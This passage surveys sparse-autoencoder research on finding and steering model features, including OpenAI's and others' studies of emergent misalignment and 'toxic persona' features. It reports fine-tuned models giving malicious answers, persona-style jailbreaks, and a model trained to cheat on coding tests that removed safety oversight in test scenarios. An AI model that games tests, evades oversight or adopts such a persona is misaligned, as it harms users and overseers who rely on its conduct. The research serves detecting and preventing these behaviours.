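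It first runs each post, together with other users' comments, through Gemma 2 9B and calculates each feature's *activation frequency*, the share of the post's tokens on which the feature is active. For feature $f$ and a post $i$ with $T_i$ tokens, this is

$$F_{i,f} = \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{j=1}^{T_i} \mathbf{1}[z_{i,j,f} > 0]$$

If a hypothetical feature 412 is active on 30 of the 200 tokens in a post about a storm, its frequency in that post is 0.15. A threshold $\tau$ on the frequency turns the feature into a classifier for the tag "rain". The classifier predicts the tag for this post with $\tau = 0.10$ but not with $\tau = 0.20$.

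The pipeline tries thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 for the fraction of a post's tokens on which a feature is active. In a post of 200 tokens, a feature must be active on more than 10 to count. A feature that responds only to a person's name, and is active twice in the post, will never match a tag, however reliably it detects the name. The method is therefore more likely to find features that stay active throughout a discussion of a topic.

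### Calibrated F1

The next step compares each feature's predictions with the tags. The ordinary F1 score depends on how common a tag is, so scores for rare and common tags are not comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen use a calibrated version, which gives the F1 that the classifier would have if every tag were equally common:

$$F1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2TP}{2TP + w \cdot FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

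$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. $\pi$ is the tag's actual share of the posts, and $\pi_0$ is a hypothetical share, which they set to 0.001.

Suppose that a weather forum has 10,000 posts and 100 of them have the tag "rain", so $\pi = 0.01$. The weight on false positives is then

$$w = \frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{0.001 \times 0.99} \approx 10.1$$

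Here are the (invented) results for feature 412 at two thresholds:

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 2 | 60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

At the higher threshold, the calibrated score is 80 / (80 + 10.1 × 2 + 60) ≈ 0.50. Ordinary F1 is greater at the lower threshold because that threshold catches more of the rain posts. The calibrated score is greater at the higher threshold because it weights false positives about ten times as heavily, so the pair "feature 412, rain" gets a score of 0.50.

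Many false positives here are not real errors, so penalising them heavily seems odd. In Jørgensen and Hansen's example, a post mentions Europe in passing but is tagged only "PhD" and "applications". A feature for Europe would be right to activate on it, yet this counts as a false positive. They hypothesise that the penalty helps because it raises the threshold, so that only posts mainly about a topic, which people tag reliably, count as positive. A simulation supports this. A later run with ordinary F1 also seemed to work well, so the calibration may not be essential.

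This dataset provides harder negative examples than the random web text in most detection tests, an advantage the paper does not discuss. The negatives for "baseball" are other posts on the sports forum, so a feature that responds to sport in general will produce many false positives. But the only labels are the forum's tags, so a feature that represents something without a tag can at best match a related tag.

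### From scores to steering

Three filters reduce the scored pairs to a short list. The first drops tags with fewer than 50 posts, because scores based on a few positives are noisy. The second requires an output score of at least 0.001, which removes features that barely promote their own top tokens when amplified. The third keeps the 50 pairs with the highest calibrated F1 among those left.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned these settings by hand on layer 32 and seven of the forums, based on how well the steered text expressed each tag. They did not use layer 17 or the other four forums for tuning, so results on those are a fairer test.

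For each pair, the model answered 20 AxBench instructions with the feature clamped to each of 20 strengths. In one of the better examples, a layer 17 feature matched to "alcohol" was active when the model was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then added a warning about excessive drinking, and the response scored 1.5. With a feature for China active, the model was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended the sights of Beijing. That response scored zero because it ignored the question.

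On several forums, average steering scores were about the same as AxBench's LoRA results, which were around 0.6 for Gemma 2 9B. SAE features for the same model had scored 0.19 and 0.14 in AxBench. Prompting still did better than steering overall, but most of that gap disappeared on the concept rating alone. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features using their Neuronpedia labels, they got poor results much like AxBench's, so their test setup alone does not explain the improvement.

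Removing the output-score filter caused only a modest loss. This matters for linking because, without the filter, the pipeline selects features only by when they are active. A feature that tracks a tag well in the input therefore often promotes the same topic in the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by contrast, features with high input scores steered poorly. The results may differ because the Stack Exchange pipeline selects features for whole topics, while the input score is based on individual tokens.

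### What else changed

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it seems because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not run LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than most Neuronpedia labels, and prompting also scored higher with the tags. LoRA and difference in means might have scored higher with them too.

The Stack Exchange pipeline also selects its features, keeping the best 50 pairs from an SAE with about 131,000 features, while AxBench sampled its 500 concepts from the whole label list. One of the pipeline's control experiments shows that this selection matters, because the selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. The results show that a dictionary contains some features that steer well and that labelled data can find them, but they don't contradict AxBench's low average for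 ordinary features.

It is less clear how the two studies differed in choosing steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned it separately for each pair and write that AxBench used one value for all features. But in the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best strength for each concept, using five instructions to choose it and five to test it. Jørgensen and Hansen used more instructions for tuning, with 15 for tuning and 5 for testing in each of many repeated splits. They also used different layers, sparser SAEs and clamping instead of adding a direction, although their tests suggest that sparsity made little difference.

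Some of the failures may be errors by the judge. A feature matched to "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and the judge gave the output a concept score of zero. A feature matched to "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, which also got zero. Other cases look more like labelling errors. A feature matched to "cavalry" changed a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, so "horses" might be a better label.

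The pipeline has not yet worked well on a second model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B properly with public SAEs.

### Steering the output language

AxBench uses synthetic examples and mostly narrow concepts. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests steering on the language of a text, a concept with plentiful labelled data. Llama 3.1 8B answers 70 questions, each asked in 32 languages, while being steered towards a chosen target language. The benchmark measures the share of answers in that language, as judged by a language classifier, and the relevance of the answers, as rated by an LLM judge. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

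The best method was difference in means on the model's activations, with 10 million tokens of text per language. The SAE counterpart calculates the same difference between average sparse codes, shifts the code in that direction and decodes it, while keeping the reconstruction error. It got half the score:

| Target language | Difference in means | SAE counterpart | Prompt with an English instruction |
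|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.5 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Chinese | 97.6 | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| Japanese | 84.6 | 10.0 | 48.0 |
| English | 95.9 | 51.2 | 7.1 |
| Maltese | 15.6 | 6.2 | 68.7 |
| Tibetan | 8.5 | 6.1 | 33.5 |

Unlike in AxBench, a simple direction beat prompting overall, but prompting was far better for several languages with less training data, such as Maltese.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the 42-point gap can't be attributed to the SAE itself. SAEs were available for only five of the model's layers, and the best SAE result comes from layer 25 while the best direct result comes from layer 20. The SAE method also changes many features at once, so its results show little about any single feature. *CLaS-Bench* mentions earlier work by Chou and colleagues (2025), who changed one SAE feature and got the target language up to 90% of the time.

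When researchers already know which concept they want, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a well-tuned supervised probe for prediction, and suggest trying a direction taken straight from the activations for control before turning to an SAE. An SAE makes more sense when researchers want to discover concepts they did not think of, or to investigate many questions with the same one. A supervised direction cannot reveal, for example, that a model's representation of "plant" includes factories unless somebody includes factories in the examples.

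### Adding the missing concepts

Searching a dictionary fails if no feature represents the concept. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens in an SAE with 65,536 features for CLIP, a model that relates images to text (*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). An automatic tool, CLIP-Dissect, labelled each feature with the best-matching concept from a list. With Broden's list, 4% of the concepts matched no feature. With two longer lists related to ImageNet, the image collection used to train the SAE, 27% and 45% matched none. Some of these concepts may still be represented, because each feature gets only one label, so a feature labelled "sofa" cannot also count as a match for "couch".

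Kulkarni and colleagues also scored each feature for interpretability, meaning how well it fits its label, and for how well it steers. For the steering score, they activated the feature while a vision-language model described a blank image in one word, then compared that word with the label. About 39% of features were above average for interpretability, 44% for steering, and 18.8% for both. The last figure depends on using the averages as cut-offs, but it is close to the 17% expected if the two scores were unrelated. A feature's interpretability is therefore a poor predictor of whether it steers.

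Their remedy, the *concept bottleneck SAE*, combines a dictionary with supervised directions. It removes the features with the lowest combined scores, keeps about 30,000, and adds a new unit for each concept on the user's list that the SAE lacks. Training leaves the remaining features fixed and gives the new units three goals:

- The whole system should reconstruct the original activations, including what the removed features used to contribute.
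- Each new unit should be active on images that show its concept. No human labels the images, because a second CLIP model estimates which concepts each one contains.
- Encoding the reconstructed activations again should give the same concepts, which encourages each unit's decoder direction to carry its concept.

In tests with the vision-language model LLaVA, interpretability and steering scores both rose, but much of the gain came from removing weak features:

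| Group of features | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Original features that were kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Complete new system | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Removing the lowest-scoring features raises the average without changing any remaining feature. The new units do add concepts that the dictionary lacked, and they steer better than the average original feature. Their advantage in interpretability is harder to judge because CLIP models produce both the training labels and the score, although the scoring model is larger. An independent check would compare the new units' activations with human labels, as Network Dissection did with Broden.

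## OpenAI's search for features behind emergent misalignment

The pipelines so far mostly looked for features that represent topics, such as plants or baseball. OpenAI has also used SAEs to look for features behind *emergent misalignment*, a behaviour that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Searching feature labels is little help here because it isn't obvious which concept connects car maintenance to bank robbery.

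### Comparing two versions of a model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and maths. They gave each model 44 prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. Their misalignment score is the share of answers that a GPT-4o judge classified as malicious, illegal or unethical. The original model scored 0%, the models trained on wrong answers mostly scored around 60%, and the model trained on insecure code scored about 20%.

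To find the features responsible, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training. They ran the 44 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and calculated how much each feature's mean activation had changed:

$$\Delta_f = \bar{z}_f^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_f^{\,\text{before}}$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and numbered the features by rank, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest increase.

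A feature can become more active without causing the behaviour, so OpenAI's researchers steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried a range of strengths on each, until more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They then picked the ten strongest features, and worked out what each one represents only after selecting them.

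Unlike ConceptViz, the method selects features without using labels, but it needs a behaviour that a judge can recognise and enough computation to steer with 1,000 features. The first step doesn't need prompts that bring out the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, feature 10 came 58th, still well within the top 1,000.

### How feature 10 became the "toxic persona"

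Feature 10 caused the most misalignment. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the research, gives examples that include a transcript of German airmen joking about attacks on civilians and a piece of fan fiction in which someone schemes to marry Harry Potter.

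In chat data, the feature is most active on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In some jailbreaks, the user asks the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Others use a different pretext, such as historical research. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary prompts, and had another model mark the ones that describe a rule-breaking character in detail. The feature's peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second result is more informative because the other jailbreaks are hard negatives, which are also designed to get past the rules but lack the character.

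On the output side, the feature's vocabulary projection gives high scores to "killing", "attackers" and "executions", along with some apparent noise such as "allot". Steering with the feature makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a simulated character with consistent traits, and called it the "toxic persona".

There is strong evidence for the "toxic" part of the label but weaker evidence for "persona". Offensive passages can activate the feature even when they don't instruct the model to play a character. A stricter test would add prompts that have the model play a harmless character, such as a pirate, and hateful texts with no identifiable speaker.

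### Steering in both directions

Turning up feature 10 raised the original model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%, about the same as after fine-tuning on bad advice. Turning up the next three features, which all relate to sarcasm, produced rates of 43%, 38% and 23%. Wang and colleagues chose these features for their effect on the same 44 prompts, which probably inflates the rates a little, but chance cannot explain the increase from feature 10.

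Subtracting feature 10 from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI reports that this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. In its summary, OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" because steered answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly.

Wang and colleagues also steered the original model with feature 10 and measured how well the steered model predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. Its loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Making the feature more active is therefore one way for the model to fit the bad answers, which helps to explain why training on them would strengthen the feature.

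### Telling misaligned models from aligned ones

The change in feature 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all nine areas. The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

Feature 10 also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. This model's misalignment score was 0% on the main test. But in scenarios that gave it a reason to remove safety oversight, it did so 46% of the time, compared with 23% for a model trained on honest solutions. A rise in feature 10's activity may therefore be an early warning of problems that the main test misses.

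The perfect separation has limits. Nine of the misaligned models were also used to produce the ranking that led to feature 10. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned answers even though feature 10 was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues argue that this is probably a different phenomenon, because those models also gave many incoherent answers. A monitor based only on feature 10 would still miss them.

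### How several features share the effect

Steering with different features produces different kinds of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured this on a larger set of prompts (all figures are percentages of answers):

| Intervention | Misaligned | Illegal recommendations | Factual errors | Satirical or absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 10, toxic persona | 57 | 54 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 89, sarcastic advice | 43 | 76 | 0 | 18 |
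| Feature 31, sarcasm and satire | 38 | 43 | 22 | 39 |
| Feature 55, sarcasm in fiction | 23 | 78 | 18 | 59 |
| Training on obviously wrong health advice | 60 | 96 | 84 | 4 |
| Training on insecure code | 20 | 14 | 12 | 2 |

No single feature matches the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. For example, feature 10 nearly reproduces the overall score of the model trained on health advice, but it causes none of the factual errors which that model makes 84% of the time.

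Some features also lose activity during fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. Turning up feature −1, which had the largest drop, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model while keeping incoherence below 1%. Turning up several others also restored good behaviour, but turning many of them down in the original model caused little misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes these features as protective, and the toxic and sarcastic features as active drivers of misalignment.

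Feature −1 also illustrates how a label depends on the texts used to choose it. The label based on web documents was "explanatory content". In chats, the feature is more active than any other on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, which led to the name "assistant persona".

### Ranking features by attribution

The features whose activations change most may not cause the behaviour, and comparing activations requires a well-behaved version of the model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) avoids both problems by ranking features by *attribution*, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a particular answer.

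They start with a prompt to which the same model sometimes gives a misaligned answer and sometimes an acceptable one. To measure a feature's contribution directly, one could set the activation along its direction to an average value and see how much less likely the answer becomes. But that takes a separate run for each of about two million features. Attribution estimates the result for all of them from the gradient $g$, which describes how the answer's loss (its negative log probability) responds to small changes in the activation vector $a$. If $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, the attribution on one token is

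$$\delta_f = -(g \cdot d_f)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_f\big)$$

Suppose the activation along a feature's direction is 2.5 above average, and $g \cdot d_f$ is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the acceptable one. The attributions are then 0.5 and −0.25, and the feature's score is the difference, 0.75. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activation is the same and only the gradients differ. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over tokens and prompts.

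OpenAI's researchers used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second behaviour, wrongly endorsing a user's beliefs. This is good evidence that attribution is the better filter for finding causes. However, the attribution formula is inaccurate if the gradient varies a lot between $a$ and $\bar{a}$. It also uses the whole activation vector instead of the SAE's code, so a feature can get a high score on tokens where the SAE has it inactive.

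The same feature ranked first for both behaviours. Steering with it also had the strongest effect, with reported increases of 53% in misalignment and 40% in wrongly endorsing beliefs. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, but steering with it produces aggressive and incendiary answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. Someone who saw only the activating texts might have called it "political commentary" and missed its connection to either behaviour.

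### Replications on open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B after training the models on bad medical advice. Some are active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, others on sarcasm or fictional villains. Setting ten chosen features to zero in one layer of each model reduced misalignment substantially but did not eliminate it.

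In Llama, the ten features also became considerably more active after training on *good* medical advice, though usually less than after training on bad advice. Comparing a misaligned model only with the original can therefore pick up general effects of fine-tuning. The results did not depend much on the random seed. In a quick check with three seeds, all ten Llama features and five of Qwen's ten were among the 200 most changed with every seed.

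Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with the first problem by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same area. They then used labels to pick 126 candidates from the most changed features in four models. Steering with 25 of them made an aligned model misbehave while keeping incoherence at or below 10%. The table compares the best feature in each model with the highest misalignment rate after fine-tuning on medical, legal or security data:

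| Model | Best single feature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.3% | 26.7% |

These rates come from eight questions and a different scoring rule, so they are not comparable with the 57% for GPT-4o.

The size of a feature's change did not predict how well it steered. In three of the models, features picked at random from the 200 that changed most produced average misalignment of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen from the same 200 by label. Labels therefore helped narrow the search, although most of the features chosen this way still failed. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it in the misaligned models.

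Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the web documents that most activated each feature. This raised the feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases. But misalignment stayed below 5% when they tested documents for three of the features, and a large share of the answers were often incoherent. Synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents produced up to 10.8% misalignment, with only 5% incoherence. So training that makes one of these features more active is not always enough to produce the behaviour.

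### Directions found without an SAE

Researchers can also find a direction for misalignment without an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who took the difference between a model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misbehave, and removing it reduced misalignment in many different models.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that such directions do not always transfer in Olmo 3.1 32B. The directions from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. In GPT-4o, feature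 10 became more active after training on either bad medical advice or insecure code, but the models differ, so this doesn't show that SAE features transfer better.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a small set of directions in Qwen 2.5 14B before any fine-tuning on bad data. Nadaf derived the directions from the difference in the model's activations on identical answers when the preceding instruction described the speaker as reckless rather than careful. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misalignment. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked the training in general and not just its spread to other topics.

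Finding a direction that controls misalignment does not require an SAE. The main advantage of an SAE is that it splits the change into parts that people can examine separately, such as sarcasm or the assistant's usual manner. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, but they give no figures.

### Is it a persona?

Li and colleagues also dispute that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. In four models trained on insecure code, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.75. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning does something other than make a model adopt a persona.

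The models behind that second average vary widely, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma 3, so it is weak evidence about personas in general. The result for the fine-tuned models is more consistent and counts against a persona that takes over equally on every prompt. But it is compatible with a persona feature that is more active on prompts similar to the training data. Measuring feature 10 on prompts close to and far from that data would test this directly.

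## Do "reasoning features" represent reasoning?

Whether feature 10 represents a persona or just toxic talk is partly a question of wording, but for *reasoning features*, later tests have cast doubt on the link between feature and concept. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long *chain of thought*, working through a problem step by step before they answer. Several teams have used SAEs to look for features involved in this process. But step-by-step text has its own vocabulary, so a feature that is active on the word "wait" can separate such text from other text about as well as a feature for changing one's mind.

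### Candidates from contrasts and from vocabulary

Most of these searches are *contrastive*. Researchers give the model text with and without reasoning and pick the features whose activations differ most. For example, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave two small Pythia models maths problems with either a chain-of-thought prompt or a plain one. Copying a small set of features from the chain-of-thought run into the plain run could make the answer more likely.

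Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from vocabulary instead. They compared word frequencies in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with those in reference solutions to the same problems. After removing words that are common in books, they picked ten that seemed to signal reasoning. Their examples of such language include "maybe" and "wait".

They then scored the 65,536 features of an SAE for layer 19 of a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Their *ReasonScore* is

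$$\text{ReasonScore}_f = \frac{\mu_f(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\, H_f^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_f(N)}{\sum_j \mu_j(N)}$$

Here $\mu_f(R)$ is the feature's mean activation near the ten words (from two tokens before each word to three after), and $\mu_f(N)$ is its mean activation everywhere else. $H_f$ is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words, and 0 if it is active around only one. For example, a feature that supplies 0.4% of all activation near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.003 if $H_f = 1$ and about half that if $H_f = 0.5$.

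Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 of them represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The score penalises features that respond to a single word, but a feature that responds to hesitant wording in general would score very highly.

### What steering showed

They steered the model with each of the 46 features, adding its decoder direction at twice its maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, nine features improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference and eight reduced it by up to four points. They tested the best nine further, along with feature 3942, which shortened the answers. The table shows four of these ten. Accuracy is in per cent and based on a majority vote over four answers:

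| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 12,000 |
| 16441 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 14,000 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 11,100 |

AIME 2024 is a maths competition with 30 problems, so the largest gain, 13.4 points, comes from four problems. The gains on MATH-500 are probably inflated, because the team used the same benchmark to choose the features. The table compares steering only with no steering, so we can't tell whether steering in a random direction would also have helped. Galichin and colleagues link better performance to longer reasoning, but the feature that raised accuracy the most, 61104, slightly shortened the output.

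They also checked whether the 46 features exist without reasoning training, by looking for close matches in other SAEs. None had a match in an SAE for the original Llama model on ordinary text, and only 4% had one when that model read chains of thought. When both the model and the text came from reasoning training, 51% to 60% had a match. This is decent evidence that the training creates or changes these directions. But the training also teaches the model when to write "wait", so it could also produce a direction that controls wording.

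### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to refute such links. Two of them had earlier used counterexamples to improve feature labels. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- **Specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
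- **No response to mere cues:** it is inactive on text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", but no reasoning.
- **Stability under paraphrase:** its activation barely changes if someone rewrites the reasoning in different words and keeps the logic.

The team tested six models, including the one that Galichin and colleagues studied, with the same SAE. The reasoning text came from chains of thought for either hard maths problems or general questions, and the ordinary text from the Pile. They took 1,000 passages from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage. They then ranked the features by *Cohen's d*, which measures the difference between two means in standard deviations:

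$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{R} - \bar{a}_{N}}{s_{pooled}}$$

For example, if a feature's mean is 3 on reasoning text and 1 on ordinary text, and the pooled standard deviation is 2.5, then $d = 0.8$. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, but many of them are mediocre classifiers. Ranking features by AUROC instead, in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, gave a top 100 with an average AUROC of only 0.67. The two reasoning datasets, one of maths and one of general questions, also produced different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, their top 100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features, although a feature for reasoning in general should appear in both.

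### Token injection

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by how strongly they activate a feature in reasoning text, then inserted three of the top ten into 64-token passages of ordinary text. They put the tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage, substituted them for random words, or added them as a comma-separated list. In four other strategies, they inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or inserted tokens along with the words that usually come before them.

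They calculated $d$ again, this time between 500 passages with the insertions and 500 without. The strategy with the largest effect determined the feature's class. An effect that was not statistically significant also counted as context-dependent. The table gives the number of features in each class for some of the tests.

| Model and reasoning text | Token-driven ($d$ ≥ 0.8) | Partially (0.5–0.8) | Weakly (0.2–0.5) | Context-dependent (< 0.2) |
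|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22, maths | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, maths | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

The study covers 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, dataset or ranking method. In the 14 main ones, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to injection. In the other eight, the range was 43% to 96%.

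These figures include weak effects, and taking the best of eight strategies raises them. The share of features with a large effect was 23% to 66% in the main configurations and only 1% to 2% in Gemma 2 2B. Injection also does not always produce as much activation as real reasoning text. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, it raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, but it raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. So a few cue words explain only part of the response of a typical candidate in that layer.

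### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for the context-dependent features, testing up to 20 features per configuration. They gave Gemini the tokens and passages that activated a feature most, and it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of activating passages that were supposed to keep their reasoning.

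A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could revise its attempts for up to ten rounds and stopped once it had three valid examples of each kind. It then gave a verdict on the feature.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations or the 126 tested in the other configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini's confidence rating was high for 236 of the 248.

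Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B clearly does not represent reasoning. It is active when a chain of thought begins "First, I need to" and goes on to count a girl's marbles, and about equally active when someone uses the same words before wiping crumbs off a table. It is inactive on a paraphrase of the marble problem that contains the same addition but begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally". Feature 934 responds to words that put steps in order, such as "then" and "next", whether the steps solve an equation or describe painting a room.

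Other counterexamples are less convincing. A supposed false positive for feature 14872 describes someone working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes. That is arguably reasoning, though not about maths. A supposed false negative for feature 491 replaces a plan for answering a question about AI ethics with a plain statement about where the risks are greatest. A feature for planning should be inactive on the new text, because it no longer contains any planning.

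The procedure also needs a positive control. Ma and colleagues don't report running it on features with an undisputed meaning, such as the one for Arabic script, so it is hard to say how many good features would survive up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. Gemini both wrote and judged the counterexamples, and people might have rejected some of them.

### A small steering study

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidate features, at the strength Galichin and colleagues used. Accuracy on AIME fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with one feature and to 10.0% with another, and did not change with the third. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the three features reduced accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two drops on GPQA are large, although the abstract calls the changes minimal. Each question has four options, so 13.6%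 is worse than guessing, and steering probably disrupted the output.

These results do not contradict the earlier gains, which came from a different model and from the best of 46 features. Neither study's steering results show what the features represent. If a feature makes a model write "wait" more often, the model may then check its work even if the feature represents only the word. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat steering a reasoning strategy as separate from identifying the computation behind it.

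### Why sparsity favours a fixed cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect cue detectors. They model the activation vector for reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that recurs in reasoning text, such as "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and its expected squared length is 1. The dictionary $W$ contains all $k$ directions, at right angles to one another, so it could represent $h$ perfectly. The code $z$ minimises

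$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, the best value for each one can be found separately. The penalty shrinks every coordinate of $h$ by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$, provided $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The varied content has a standard deviation of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ along each direction, so as the number of directions grows, more of its coordinates fall below the threshold. The theorem bounds the expected squared size of what remains:

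$$E\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\Psi(u), \qquad \Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The number $u$ is the threshold measured in standard deviations of the content. Take $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so that the threshold is 0.1 and the cue always keeps a strength of 0.9:

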